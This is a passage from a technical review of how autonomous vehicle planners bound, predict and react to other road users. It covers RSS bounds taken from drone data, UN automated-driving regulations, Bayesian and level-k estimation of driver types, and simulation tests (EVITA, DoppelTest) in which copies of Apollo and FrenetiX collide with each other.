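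Certad and colleagues derived such bounds from real traffic. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The video shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Their program treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, searched for moments that matched one of four situations, and kept the most extreme value for each type of road user. The study has no values for reaction time because the recordings did not provide them.

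| Road user | Hardest braking when ahead of the car | Strongest acceleration when behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Car, van or bus | 2.0 m/s² (328 cases) | 2.7 m/s² (352 cases) |
| Motorcyclist | 1.9 m/s² (17 cases) | 2.2 m/s² (20 cases) |
| Cyclist | 2.5 m/s² (132 cases) | 1.8 m/s² (130 cases) |
| Pedestrian | 1.0 m/s² (3 cases) | 0.9 m/s² (2 cases) |

The differences between types are plausible. For example, cyclists alongside a car wandered by up to 0.66 m, and vehicles by up to 0.10 m. But several of the numbers would be dangerous as safety limits. No vehicle in those 328 cases made an emergency stop, so the bound on braking was 2.0 m/s², a quarter of the 8 m/s² in the RSS example. With that value and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a safe gap of zero.

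The lower bound on braking has the opposite problem. The gentlest braking by any vehicle behind the ego car was 0.0001 m/s², presumably from a driver who had barely slowed. If a follower could brake no harder than that, the safe gap at 20 m/s would be more than 2,000 km. Light braking in ordinary traffic doesn't show how hard a driver would brake in an emergency.

Recordings can correct a designer's guesses about ordinary driving, but three hours of video contain too few emergencies to set the limits. More video would help, but the most extreme value in a data set never gets less extreme as more data is added, so somebody still has to decide when a certain kind of braking is too rare to prepare for. The definition requires a measurable rate but doesn't specify what that rate should be.

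### Computing every position others could legally reach

RSS has a separate formula for each situation. An alternative is to compute everywhere another road user could be. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) defines a reachable set as the area a road user can physically and legally reach by a given time. If the ego vehicle's path stays outside the reachable sets of all others, nobody can hit it without breaking a traffic rule or exceeding the assumed limits.

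Suppose a car on a side road approaches at 10 m/s. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s², and the speed limit is 50 km/h. It will have covered between 6 and 11 m after one second, about 6 to 24 m after two, and about 6 to 38 m after three. This range grows so fast that if a planner had to avoid all of it far into the future, its vehicle would have nowhere to go. This may be why Naumann and colleagues describe guarantees of this kind, and those of RSS, as covering the next one or two seconds.

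Traffic rules keep the sets manageable. According to Naumann and colleagues, the engineer Matthias Althoff and his co-workers leave out any behaviour for which the other driver alone would be to blame. An oncoming car's set then excludes the ego vehicle's lane, even though the car could swerve into it. As in RSS, safety then depends on other planners following the same rules. If one company's cars cross a solid line to get round a parked van, another company's car that has excluded that area from its calculations is not protected there.

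Geisslinger and colleagues instead use the sets to decide how much weight to give each risk. Their planner uses a neural network's probabilistic forecast to calculate the risk that each possible path would impose on everyone. If a potential collision lies inside the other road user's reachable set, that person has done nothing wrong and the risk to them counts in full. If it lies outside, the other party would be responsible, and the planner gives that risk less weight, but never zero. One reason they offer is that pedestrians might otherwise learn to step out in front of automated cars, knowing the cars will stop.

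### What the UN rules require

International vehicle regulations already use foreseeability as a standard. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. The system must anticipate what other road users may do, and it must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another, which is almost exactly the fifth RSS rule.

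The original 2021 text of Regulation 157, as the legal database Lexploria carries it, requires an automated car to avoid a collision when another vehicle cuts in. The duty applies only if the other vehicle keeps a steady, lower speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and it leaves a minimum time to collision. In other conditions, the benchmark is what a competent and careful human driver could do. Peter Wagner of the German Aerospace Centre has worked out first steps for adding a driver that follows Regulation 157 to the SUMO simulator. Such a driver would give researchers an agent type whose assumptions are public.

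Newer rules, which cover automated driving in general, contain fewer numbers. A UN forum approved them in June 2026, in two versions that regulators had written in parallel under separate treaties (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft of one version as requiring that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements.

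The other version, Regulation 185, covers trucks and buses as well as cars. Its drafters rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, with no approach presumed better than another. The draft also limits caution through a provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed clarification that the provision still permits normal interaction, such as slowing for traffic lights.

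Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected its entry into force to take about a month, but the official notice by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Even then, it would not apply in Austin, because the United States has not joined the treaty behind it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the US road safety agency NHTSA is updating its own voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

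Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to give all manufacturers the same assumptions, but regulators have instead asked each manufacturer to justify its own. Two approved cars could therefore make different assumptions about how hard the car ahead may brake, and that mismatch is enough to break the RSS proof.

### What must be predictable for each agent type

The bounds that a planner most needs differ from one agent type to another:

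| Agent type | What a planner must be able to predict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | Hardest braking when ahead; slowest response and weakest braking when behind | One extra second of response time adds 33 m to the safe gap in the example |
| Automated car | The same bounds, and what it does when unsure, such as stopping in its lane | The maker chooses the values and may change them with an update |
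| Truck | Weakest braking, length, and the area it hides from view | Weaker braking means a longer gap behind the vehicle ahead |
| Cyclist | Sideways drift, changes of heading, hardest braking | Drift is several times larger than a car's |
| Pedestrian | When they might step into the road, and how fast | They can set off or turn within a single step, and may count on the car to stop |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. Certad and colleagues have 1,464 cases of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car but no separate class for trucks. Their fastest pedestrian moved at 8.2 m/s, close to a sprint. A planner that prepared for that speed from everyone on the pavement would hardly move in a city centre. It could use narrower bounds if it learned how a particular person behaves, but it might learn this incorrectly.

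### People who break the bounds

Human drivers have not agreed to such a contract. They brake harder than expected, look at their phones and drive on the wrong side of the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. Hasuo calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to prevent all accidents, because other vehicles, especially those with human drivers, may not follow the rules.

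One reply is to widen the bounds until they cover nearly everyone, but preparing for a car that could stop dead adds 25 m to the gap in the example. On a busy road, another driver would probably move into a space that long. The gap would then be unsafe again, and the automated car would have to brake.

Hasuo replies instead that the rules remain useful after a crash because they identify who broke them. But this account of blame is incomplete. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) object that RSS holds a driver responsible for departing from the prescribed response without explicitly modelling whether the departure caused the collision. Being blameless also does not protect a car's passengers when another vehicle hits it.

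A better defence is that the proof still limits how often crashes happen. If the automated car follows the rules and its equipment works, a collision can occur only in an encounter where somebody else exceeded the bounds, so collisions cannot be more frequent than such encounters. The guarantee is then statistical, and only as good as the estimate of how often people exceed the bounds. The fifth rule should reduce collisions further, since it requires a car to avoid a crash that would be another driver's fault, but the following-distance proof does not show that the car will succeed.

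Simulations often avoid the objection by accident. When IDM cars stand in for people, they are never distracted, so they rarely exceed the bounds that a planner assumes. A fairer test would let some simulated people exceed those bounds about as often as real drivers do, and would record for each collision whether anyone had. Researchers could then separate collisions that happened while the planner's assumptions held from those in which a driver had broken them.

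## How can a vehicle tell what kind of driver it is facing?

Bounds on braking and acceleration are the same whether the other driver is about to give way or push through. A planner that relies only on these bounds has to prepare for a driver who pushes through, so it will wait at many gaps it could have used. To use those gaps, it has to estimate the type of driver it is facing from only a few seconds of the other car's movement.

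### Updating a belief

The usual method starts from a list of candidate types. Each type is a complete rule for driving that gives a probability for every action the other car might take next. The planner gives each type a starting probability, called a prior, and raises or lowers it according to how well the type predicted what the other car did. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, write this as

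$$\Pr(\theta\mid H_t)=\frac{P(\theta)\,L(H_t\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,L(H_t\mid\theta')}$$

where $\theta$ is a type, $P(\theta)$ its prior, $H_t$ everything observed up to time $t$, and $L$ the probability of those observations if the driver is of that type.

Suppose a planner starts with a probability of 0.8 that an approaching driver is yielding and 0.2 that the driver is assertive. A yielding driver fails to slow with probability 0.2, and an assertive one with probability 0.9. If the car fails to slow, the planner multiplies each starting probability by the matching probability of not slowing, which gives $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ for yielding and $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ for assertive. The probability that the driver is assertive therefore rises to $0.18/0.34\approx0.53$. If the car also fails to slow at a second independent observation, the probability rises to about 0.84, and after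 a third to about 0.96. If the car had slowed at the first observation, the probability would have dropped to about 0.03.

Successive observations of a driver are correlated, because one who hasn't slowed by now will probably not have slowed a tenth of a second later either, whatever their type. Suppose a yielding driver who has failed to slow once does so again with probability 0.6, and an assertive one with probability 0.95. The second observation then raises the probability that the driver is assertive only to 0.64. A planner that treats every time step as independent evidence will reach high confidence much too quickly.

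The planner then has to choose an action while the other driver's type is still uncertain. It calculates how good each action would be against each type and weights the results by the probabilities. Suppose that pulling out saves 4 seconds if the other driver yields and loses 20 seconds to braking and backing up if not. With the original prior, pulling out has an expected value of $0.8\times4-0.2\times20=-0.8$ seconds, so the car should wait. A planner that considered only the most likely type would pull out, because the driver is probably yielding.

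Albrecht and colleagues show that the predictions eventually become correct if the driver's type never changes, the true type is on the list, and no type on the list starts with a probability of zero. In their experiments with 78 simple two-player games, the planner had ten candidate types and often identified the right one within three to five rounds.

### When the true type is not on the list

The probabilities always add up to 1, so some type on the list must get the highest probability even if none of them fits the driver. Suppose the driver in the example is distracted, rather than yielding or assertive, and slows at half of the observations, at random. After twenty observations, ten with slowing and ten without, the planner assigns a 99.9% probability to the yielding type and wrongly predicts that the car will slow 80% of the time. Further observations would bring the probability of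 the yielding type even closer to 1.

A driver who changes type can cause a different failure. If the only types on the list are "always yields" and "never yields", a driver who yields once and refuses once fits neither. Both products are then zero, and the formula is undefined.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, deal with missing types by also estimating how well the model fits. Their planner considers two roles for the human driver, one who accommodates the automated car and one who expects to be accommodated. In either role, the driver chooses a trajectory $u$ with probability

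$$\Pr(u)\propto e^{\beta R(u)}$$

where $R(u)$ is how much the driver gains from that trajectory. If $\beta$ is large, the driver reliably picks the best one. If $\beta$ is near zero, every trajectory is about equally likely. When neither role explains the driver's movements, the planner's belief shifts towards a low $\beta$, and its safety monitor goes back to preparing for anything the other car could physically do.

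The test used a simulated car merging into a roundabout, with 20 encounters in each condition. In the hardest condition, the other car was scripted to hold its steering and acceleration constant, as a distracted driver might. The merging car collided in 25% of encounters with the version that estimated only the role, and in none with the version that also estimated $\beta$. When the other driver did fit the model, the safety monitor intervened about a fifth as often as one that always assumed the worst. The sample is small, though. A monitor that failed in one encounter in ten would still complete 20 encounters without a collision about 12% of the time.

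### Wrong beliefs about where others are going

Many planners consider only one type of driver. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (Mondelli, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner that assumes every other vehicle will stay in its lane at its current speed. The planner updates that speed as the other vehicle moves, but nothing it observes can change the assumption, because it has no alternative to compare it with.

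Their traffic simulator is "promptable", which means a researcher can give each simulated driver a goal position and let a neural network drive the car there. The drivers don't know each other's goals. The researchers describe this as a key source of hazards, since drivers "commit to incorrect beliefs" and act on them.

In each test, the automated car had to move into the right-hand lane of a motorway near one other car. A search program chose goals for the other car that were likely to bring the two close together, and the researchers compared the results with goals spread evenly over the road ahead. Each figure comes from 75 runs:

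| Where the other car started | Collisions, spread-out goals | Collisions, searched goals |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% |
| In front, to the right | 12% | 35% |
| Behind | 3% | 21% |

The typical collisions did not require absurd behavior from either car. When the other car started in front, it braked, and the automated car had left too little room because it expected the other car to keep its speed. When the other car started behind, it overtook the automated car and moved into the same lane ahead of it.

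This experiment used two different kinds of planner, one that solved an optimisation problem and one that was a neural network trained on traffic data. The searched goals were meant to cause trouble, so their collision rates don't show how often such crashes would happen on a road. The method also leaves out drunk, distracted and panicking drivers, as Mondelli and colleagues point out.

### Level-k reasoning

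Level-k reasoning, an idea from game theory, can supply the driver types on a planner's list. It defines each type by how deeply the driver reasons about other drivers' decisions. A level-0 driver doesn't think about other people's decisions. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is level-0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 driver assumes everyone else is level-1, and so on. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method in which each vehicle keeps a probability for each level the other driver might have and updates these probabilities as above.

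Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle*, used these levels to fill junctions that have no traffic lights. Every quarter of a second, a level-k car chooses the sequence of four actions that maximises

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{3}0.8^{\tau}\,R\big(s_\tau,\,a_\tau,\,a^{(k-1)}_{\text{others},\tau}\big)$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the predicted traffic state, $a_\tau$ is the car's own action, and $a^{(k-1)}_{\text{others},\tau}$ is what the others would do if they were one level lower. The reward $R$ penalises collisions most heavily and also covers staying on the road, keeping a distance and making progress.

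In this model, a level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles, so in practice it keeps driving and others have to get out of its way. A level-1 driver expects others to behave like this, so it gives way. A level-2 driver expects others to give way, so it keeps driving.

Two level-1 cars tend to stall, like the two waiting cars on the narrow street, because each keeps expecting the other to drive through. Two level-2 cars tend to collide because each expects the other to stop. A level-1 and a level-2 car usually avoid both problems. The level-2 car correctly identifies the other as level-1, while the level-1 car mistakes the level-2 car for a level-0 driver. This mistake does no harm because level-0 and level-2 drivers behave similarly.

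All these results depend on the assumed behaviour of level-0 drivers. If level-0 drivers always gave way, level-1 drivers would push through and level-2 drivers would wait. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) criticises level-k models for this dependence, and adds that human driving in real traffic data is too diverse to fit easily into a single framework.

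### The intersection experiment

Tian and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated episodes for each condition. They varied the type of junction (four-way, T-shaped or roundabout), the number of cars, the ego vehicle's level, and the levels of the other cars, which were all level-1, all level-2, or a mixture in which each car had an equal chance of being either. An episode was a success if the ego vehicle avoided both collision and deadlock.

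| Ego vehicle | Other cars | Success rate compared with the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | Level-2 | Among the highest |
| Level-2 | Level-1 | Among the highest |
| Either | Mixed | In between |
| Level-2 | Level-2 | The lowest |

The success rate fell as the number of cars grew, and it was highest at roundabouts. The measure combines safety and liveness, so a low rate could come from crashes or from cars that never moved. Level-1 and level-2 cars run the same algorithm with the same reward and differ only in what they assume about others.

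The researchers next tested two automated cars in this traffic, on a model of a Los Angeles neighbourhood with four junctions. One car estimated each driver's level and planned its response. The other followed a simple rule of giving way to any car within 14 m whose path crossed its own. This time they counted collisions and deadlocks separately. For the car that estimated levels, both were rarest in level-1 traffic and most common in level-2 traffic, with the mixture in between. The rule-based car collided less often in dense traffic than in moderate traffic, but only because it kept giving way and got stuck far more often.

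The car that estimated levels did better overall, but the comparison favours it because every driver it met was one of the two types on its list and the researchers had not yet tuned the rule-based car. When they tuned that car with 15 other cars on the road, a distance setting of 11.5 to 13 m worked well in all three kinds of traffic, while 6 to 7.5 m worked well only among level-1 cars. A single well-chosen distance may therefore reduce the need to estimate driver types.

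Caution could also cause a crash. In one run, the rule-based car stopped inside a roundabout for a car on its right that was still some distance away. A level-2 car on its left predicted that it would keep going, didn't slow down, and hit it.

### How far ahead to predict

Even when a planner has identified the driver's type correctly, its predictions contain errors, which add up the further ahead it looks. Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025) analyse this mathematically in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic* for one automated car and one human driver. The human has "bounded rationality", meaning they look only a short way ahead and choose the best action plus a random error. The automated car predicts the human's actions, also with a random error, and plans $L$ steps ahead. Beyond that, it relies on a rough estimate of how good its position will be, which it improves with experience.

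They prove an upper limit on how much worse the automated car does than a perfect planner would:

$$\text{shortfall}\le\gamma^{L}\mu_v+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(V_{\max}+lR_{\max})\,\gamma^{l}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(l)}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mu_v$ is the average error in the long-range estimate, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest total. $\mathcal{E}(l)$ measures the prediction error that has built up after $l$ steps. If the error at each step is $\mu$ in the same direction, $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(l)}=\mu\,l(l+1)/2$, which is $\mu$ after one step and $10\mu$ after four.

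A longer horizon shrinks the first term, because the car relies less on its rough estimate, but it adds more prediction error to the second. The best horizon depends on how good the predictions are. With $\gamma=0.85$, $\mu_v=V_{\max}=10$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the limit is lowest at these values:

| Prediction error $\mu$ per step | Best horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6 steps |
| 0.02 | 3 steps |
| 0.08 | 1 step |

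Wang and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that optimizing a proxy for a goal too hard eventually damages the goal. Here the proxy is the prediction of how the human will behave.

In a second result, which covers both drivers together, the part of the limit that comes from the long-range estimate fades as they interact more often. The parts that come from the human's errors and from mispredicting the human remain, because in this model neither driver gets better at those. Designers should therefore gain more from improving predictions than from improving the long-range estimate. In one of the paper's examples, halving the prediction error cuts the limit from 4,000 to 1,800, or by 55% (the paper gives 30%). In another, halving the error in the long-range estimate cuts it only from 51.41 to 51.38. But the two examples start from such different totals that they can't share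 settings, which weakens the comparison.

These are theoretical limits, and the actual shortfall could be much smaller. The charts plot the formulas for chosen values, with no simulated cars. The model also assumes that the human correctly predicts the automated car's next few moves, which is doubtful for someone who has never encountered a robotaxi. It treats a prediction error as a random amount added to the true action, but a planner that mistakes an assertive driver for a yielding one predicts the wrong manoeuvre altogether.

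### Is there time to find out?

A merge may be over before the planner has learned anything useful about the other driver, because the evidence arrives late. In *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2018) note that cautious and aggressive drivers may act identically while the cars are far apart. The planner then learns something only once the cars are close, when it has the least time left to use it. Computing adds little delay. Their planner took 34 milliseconds on a laptop to update its estimate of the other driver's type and choose an action.

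Their planner gets round this by trusting recent evidence heavily. If $p$ is its probability that the other driver is aggressive, each informative observation changes it to

$$p_{\text{new}}=0.4\,p+0.6\,x$$

where $x$ is 1 if the driver just acted aggressively and 0 if not. The planner treats the driver as aggressive when $p$ is at least 0.5. With these numbers, one observation always settles the matter: after an aggressive action $p$ is at least 0.6, and after a cautious one it is at most 0.4. The planner is quick because it effectively ignores everything before the latest informative observation.

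The quick updating was useful when a person at a keyboard accelerated towards the roundabout, realised he was too close, and braked. The automated car first gave way, then changed its estimate and went ahead. It would change its estimate just as quickly if a driver only lifted off the accelerator for a moment. In 1,000 runs against simulated drivers of the two listed types, 93.4% ended without a collision, a deadlock or a car leaving its lane or the road. In 70 runs against seven human operators, 88.6% did. The researchers suggest that people may have driven more aggressively than usual because nothing was at stake. The method in the 2019 study could update too slowly. In one run, the automated car and a cautious driver gave way to each other for so long that the researchers counted it as a deadlock.

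A car can also identify a driver's type faster by provoking a reaction. Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions Applied on Autonomous Driving*, let their planner edge half a metre towards the next lane and measure the response of the driver there. They rewarded it for actions that reduced its uncertainty about other drivers. Its beliefs were accurate 82–88% of the time with this reward, compared with 79–81% without it. The other cars used the Intelligent Driver Model, with yielding switched on in half of the tests, rather than any of the level-k models the planner considered. They started at only 3 m/s, and the automated car had 100 m before it reached an obstacle. At that speed, covering the distance would take over half a minute, far longer than a motorway merge allows.

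If useful evidence arrives about once a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 60 m of slip road left can make at most three observations. In the yielding-or-assertive example, it would pull out after seeing the other car slow once, because the probability that the driver is assertive is then only 0.03. But one driver in five is assertive, and one in ten of those also slows, so in 2% of encounters the car would pull out in front of someone who doesn't intend to yield. Waiting for a second independent sign cuts this to 0.2% but uses another 20 m of road.

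The objection therefore holds for safety. No merge is long enough to reduce those errors to a level that gives an acceptable crash rate, so the car still needs the fixed bounds to be able to brake or abandon the manoeuvre when its estimate is wrong. The objection is a much weaker argument against estimating driver types at all. A car that can still get out safely loses only a few seconds when it guesses wrong, and it no longer has to wait for every driver who would have let it in.

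## What collisions appear when several automated vehicles react to each other?

The methods described so far treat the other car as something to predict. If that car also runs a planner, it makes its own predictions and responds to the first car's movements. In Cavaleri and colleagues' opening example, an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle on a fixed path. When they replace the scripted vehicle with a second automated car that has the same start and goal, the two cars collide.

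### How two careful planners collide

Suppose two cars approach a merging point from different lanes, each 60 m away and travelling at 10 m/s, so that both would arrive after 6 seconds. Each car's planner predicts that the other car will keep its speed, so it accelerates its own car to 12 m/s. According to that prediction, its car should arrive after 5 seconds, when the other is still 10 m short of the merge.

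The plan works against a scripted car but fails against a copy of the same planner, because the other car also speeds up and both arrive after 5 seconds. Each planner's forecast was reasonable at the time but became wrong when the other planner responded.

Planners repeat their calculations many times a second, so both will soon detect the error. But each then repeats the flaw by forecasting that the other car will hold its new speed, for example 12 m/s. If both respond in the same way again, the cars are still level, with less road left. They may brake to a standstill in time, or they may run out of room.

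An encounter can be safer when a planner controls both vehicles. In the CommonRoad intersection test described earlier, FrenetiX collided with a recorded vehicle but not with a copy of itself. Simulations with scripted traffic can therefore produce collisions that wouldn't happen if both vehicles reacted, and miss others that would.

### How EVITA searches for trouble

Cavaleri and colleagues built a tool called EVITA (Evolutionary Interaction Testing Approach) to find such encounters automatically. It searches for interactions, meaning cases where a car has changed its plan and something in the scene probably caused the change.

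With Apollo, EVITA can read both from the planner's messages. With FrenetiX, which replans at every step, it has to measure whether the new plan really differs from the old one. It adds up the distances between the positions in the two plans:

$$D=\sum_{j}\left\lVert \hat p_{i}(t_j)-\hat p_{i-1}(t_j)\right\rVert$$

Here $\hat p_i(t_j)$ is the position planned at step $i$ for the future time $t_j$, and the sum covers the times that both plans include. A plan that shifts sideways by 0.2 m at each of 30 future times has a $D$ of 6 m. If $D$ exceeds a threshold and another vehicle is close by, EVITA counts an interaction. This can produce false alarms, since a car may change its plan for an unrelated reason while another is near. Cavaleri and colleagues inspected a sample and judged the effect negligible.

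The search works like selective breeding:

1. EVITA creates ten random scenarios. Each has between two and eight cars (at most five with Apollo), with a starting position, speed and goal for every car.
2. It discards scenarios that make no sense, such as those with an unreachable goal or with two cars in one lane too close together to avoid a crash.
3. It runs the rest and scores them.
4. It makes new scenarios from the best ones, by moving a car's start by up to 50 m, changing its goal, adding or removing a car, or combining cars from two scenarios. Then it repeats the process.

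In EVITA, a scenario scores well if it has many interactions, differs from earlier scenarios in its mix of interactions, and needs few cars. A swerve to the left and a hard slowdown count as different interactions. EVITA does not reward collisions, because a search that rewards failures directly tends to find the same failure repeatedly.

### Collisions between copies of FrenetiX and Apollo

Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also fills a scene with several automated cars. For FrenetiX, they used maps of two suburban roads and three stretches of American highway, gave each tool three hours per map, and repeated the experiment ten times. EVITA found more kinds of collision on all five maps. It also found more collisions in total on four of them, with no significant difference on the fifth, a suburban road in Cologne.

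The researchers classified collisions by the part of the car that was hit, the relative speed and the angle, which gives 968 possible combinations. Most collisions happened at relative speeds of around 10 or 20 km/h and at shallow angles, which they attribute to failed overtaking. FrenetiX mostly responded to other cars by changing direction and seldom changed speed. This fits the mechanism above, since moving sideways into free space is safe only if the other car doesn't move into the same space.

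The Apollo tests used a street in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and another by stop signs. EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds there, and DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. Most were side impacts.

Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results support this, but the Apollo results don't. With Apollo, EVITA found more than three times as many kinds of collision as DoppelTest, although the two tools produced similar numbers of interactions and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied. Something else in EVITA's search must have helped, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

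### What DoppelTest found in Apollo

DoppelTest is designed to make it easy to assign blame for a collision. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to find collisions that Apollo's developers could do something about. They first ran one Apollo car among scripted vehicles that moved at constant speed and did not react to other traffic. In 240 hours this produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions. The scripted vehicle was at fault in all of them, and in 1,097 it had driven into the back of the Apollo car.

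DoppelTest puts a copy of Apollo 7.0 in every car. Each copy receives the exact positions of the others, so perception errors cannot cause collisions. If two cars collide, at least one copy of Apollo must have made a mistake.

In the same 240 hours, DoppelTest found 165 scenarios with a collision or another violation. The researchers checked each by hand and removed 42 in which a scripted pedestrian had walked into a slow car. The remaining 123 came from eight types of bug:

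| Type of bug | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reacts too late when another road user changes direction | 41 |
| Doesn't stop completely at a stop sign | 33 |
| Overlooks a slow road user moving into its path | 19 |
| Predicts the wrong path for another road user | 12 |
| Uses the oncoming lane unsafely to pass an obstacle | 9 |
| Drives on at a red light after stopping on the line | 5 |
| Overtakes at a junction when it should give way | 2 |
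| Fails to find a route | 2 |

Only 83 of these 123 cases are collisions. The other 40 are failures such as rolling past a stop sign, which an Apollo car could also do on an empty road. The total therefore overstates how much of the danger came from cars reacting to each other.

One collision shows clearly how such reactions can build on each other. It involved three Apollo cars on a two-way street:

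1. A green car has stopped in its lane. A yellow car behind it pulls into the oncoming lane to pass.
2. A red car approaches in that lane. The yellow car gives way by stopping on the centre line.
3. The red car now treats the yellow car as a stationary obstacle and crosses the centre line to get round it. Halfway through, it finds the green car in the way and stops too.
4. Since the red car has stopped, the yellow car resumes its return to its own lane. The green car is by now driving along that lane at 10 m/s, and the yellow car hits it.

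The yellow car stopped because of the red car, then moved again because of how the red car responded to the stop. This sequence could not have occurred with a scripted red car, which would have driven past the yellow car or crashed into it.

Apollo has a setting that forbids crossing the centre line, which would have prevented the crash. Huai and colleagues call this only a partial fix. It would improve safety but reduce liveness, the car's ability to keep making progress, because a car sometimes has to cross the line to get past a stopped vehicle. They suggest instead that cars check the lane more carefully before they return to it.

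### Mutual reaction and difference of algorithm

EVITA and DoppelTest each ran copies of a single planner in every test. Their results show that mutual reaction between vehicles is dangerous, but not what happens when the vehicles run different algorithms. Cavaleri and colleagues describe their work as a step towards testing cars from different manufacturers, but neither study tested FrenetiX and Apollo together.

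Separating the two causes would take several versions of the same encounter. Suppose planners A and B can each avoid a scripted car in it:

| Who meets | If mutual reaction alone is enough | If the difference between planners matters |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | Collision | No collision |
| B and B | Collision, if B reacts as A does | No collision |
| A and B | Collision, if B reacts as A does | Collision |

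A collision between cars running planners A and B is evidence that the difference between the planners causes the problem only if neither planner collides with a copy of itself. The researcher would also have to swap the planners' roles, because a car joining a road has a different task from a car already on it.

It isn't obvious whether two copies of one planner or two different planners would do worse together. Copies are likely to make the same choice at the same moment, as in the merging example, and different planners might avoid this. But a planner may be good at predicting cars that drive as it does and bad at predicting others. With different planners, DoppelTest's method of assigning blame would also stop working, because testers couldn't tell from a crash between two companies' cars whose software needed fixing.

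Both tools search for dangerous situations, so the 53 and 30 collisions on the Sunnyvale street measure how well they search. The counts don't show how often Apollo cars would collide in ordinary traffic.

### Four autopilots in the same kinds of situation

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots that come with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL, and showed that these planners drive differently. Tests with copies of one planner may therefore be a poor substitute for mixed tests.

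Each autopilot had to merge, change lanes, or cross a junction while another car approached with priority. The researchers concentrated on distances at which it had only just enough room to go. For a merge, they calculated the smallest safe distance $x_a$ between the approaching car and the merging point as

$$x_a = v_l\,t + B(v_l)$$

where $v_l$ is the speed limit, $t$ is the time the merging car needs to reach the merging point, and $B(v_l)$ is the approaching car's braking distance. An Apollo car that is 6.1 m from the merge at 5 m/s needs about 1.1 seconds. At 80 km/h, the approaching car covers 24.6 m in that time and then needs 59.5 m to stop, so it must be at least 84.1 m away.

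The share of tests that ended in a collision varied widely:

| Autopilot | Merging | Changing lanes | Crossing at a yield sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| CARLA | 9.0% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 13.4% |

Autoware had no lane-change collisions because it never changed lanes in any of the 381 tests. Apollo's low lane-change collision rate is also misleading, because its software failed in 25% of the lane-change tests, and in another 8% the car got stuck partway and blocked the approaching car. Apollo never collided at the yield sign, but in 55% of tests there it broke a rule by stopping inside the junction or being there at the same time as the other car.

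These percentages depend on how the researchers chose the tests. They added more tests wherever an autopilot switched between waiting and going, and they calculated the critical distances from each autopilot's own braking and acceleration. The table is therefore better evidence of differences in behavior among the four autopilots than of differences in safety. *Text2Scenario* (2025) offers some further support, listing 54 safety violations for Apollo and 48 for Autoware, but 125 for Interfuser and 128 for Dora-RS. Part of the gap may come from the separate software each system needs to connect to the simulator.

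Some failures occurred only within a very narrow range of conditions. All eight of Apollo's merging collisions happened when it started from rest with the other car 90 m away. It waited until that car reached the merging point and then drove into its side. Apollo waited safely at 85 m and merged safely at 95 m, so a random test could easily miss the distance in between.

The approaching car's reaction mattered too, and could make Apollo less likely to pull out into a larger gap. When Apollo came to the merge at 15 m/s, it often went first if the other car started 65 to 80 m away, but waited if that car started 90 to 150 m away. The more distant car had time to shift sideways within its lane and drive past, while the closer car did not and stopped, which let Apollo go.

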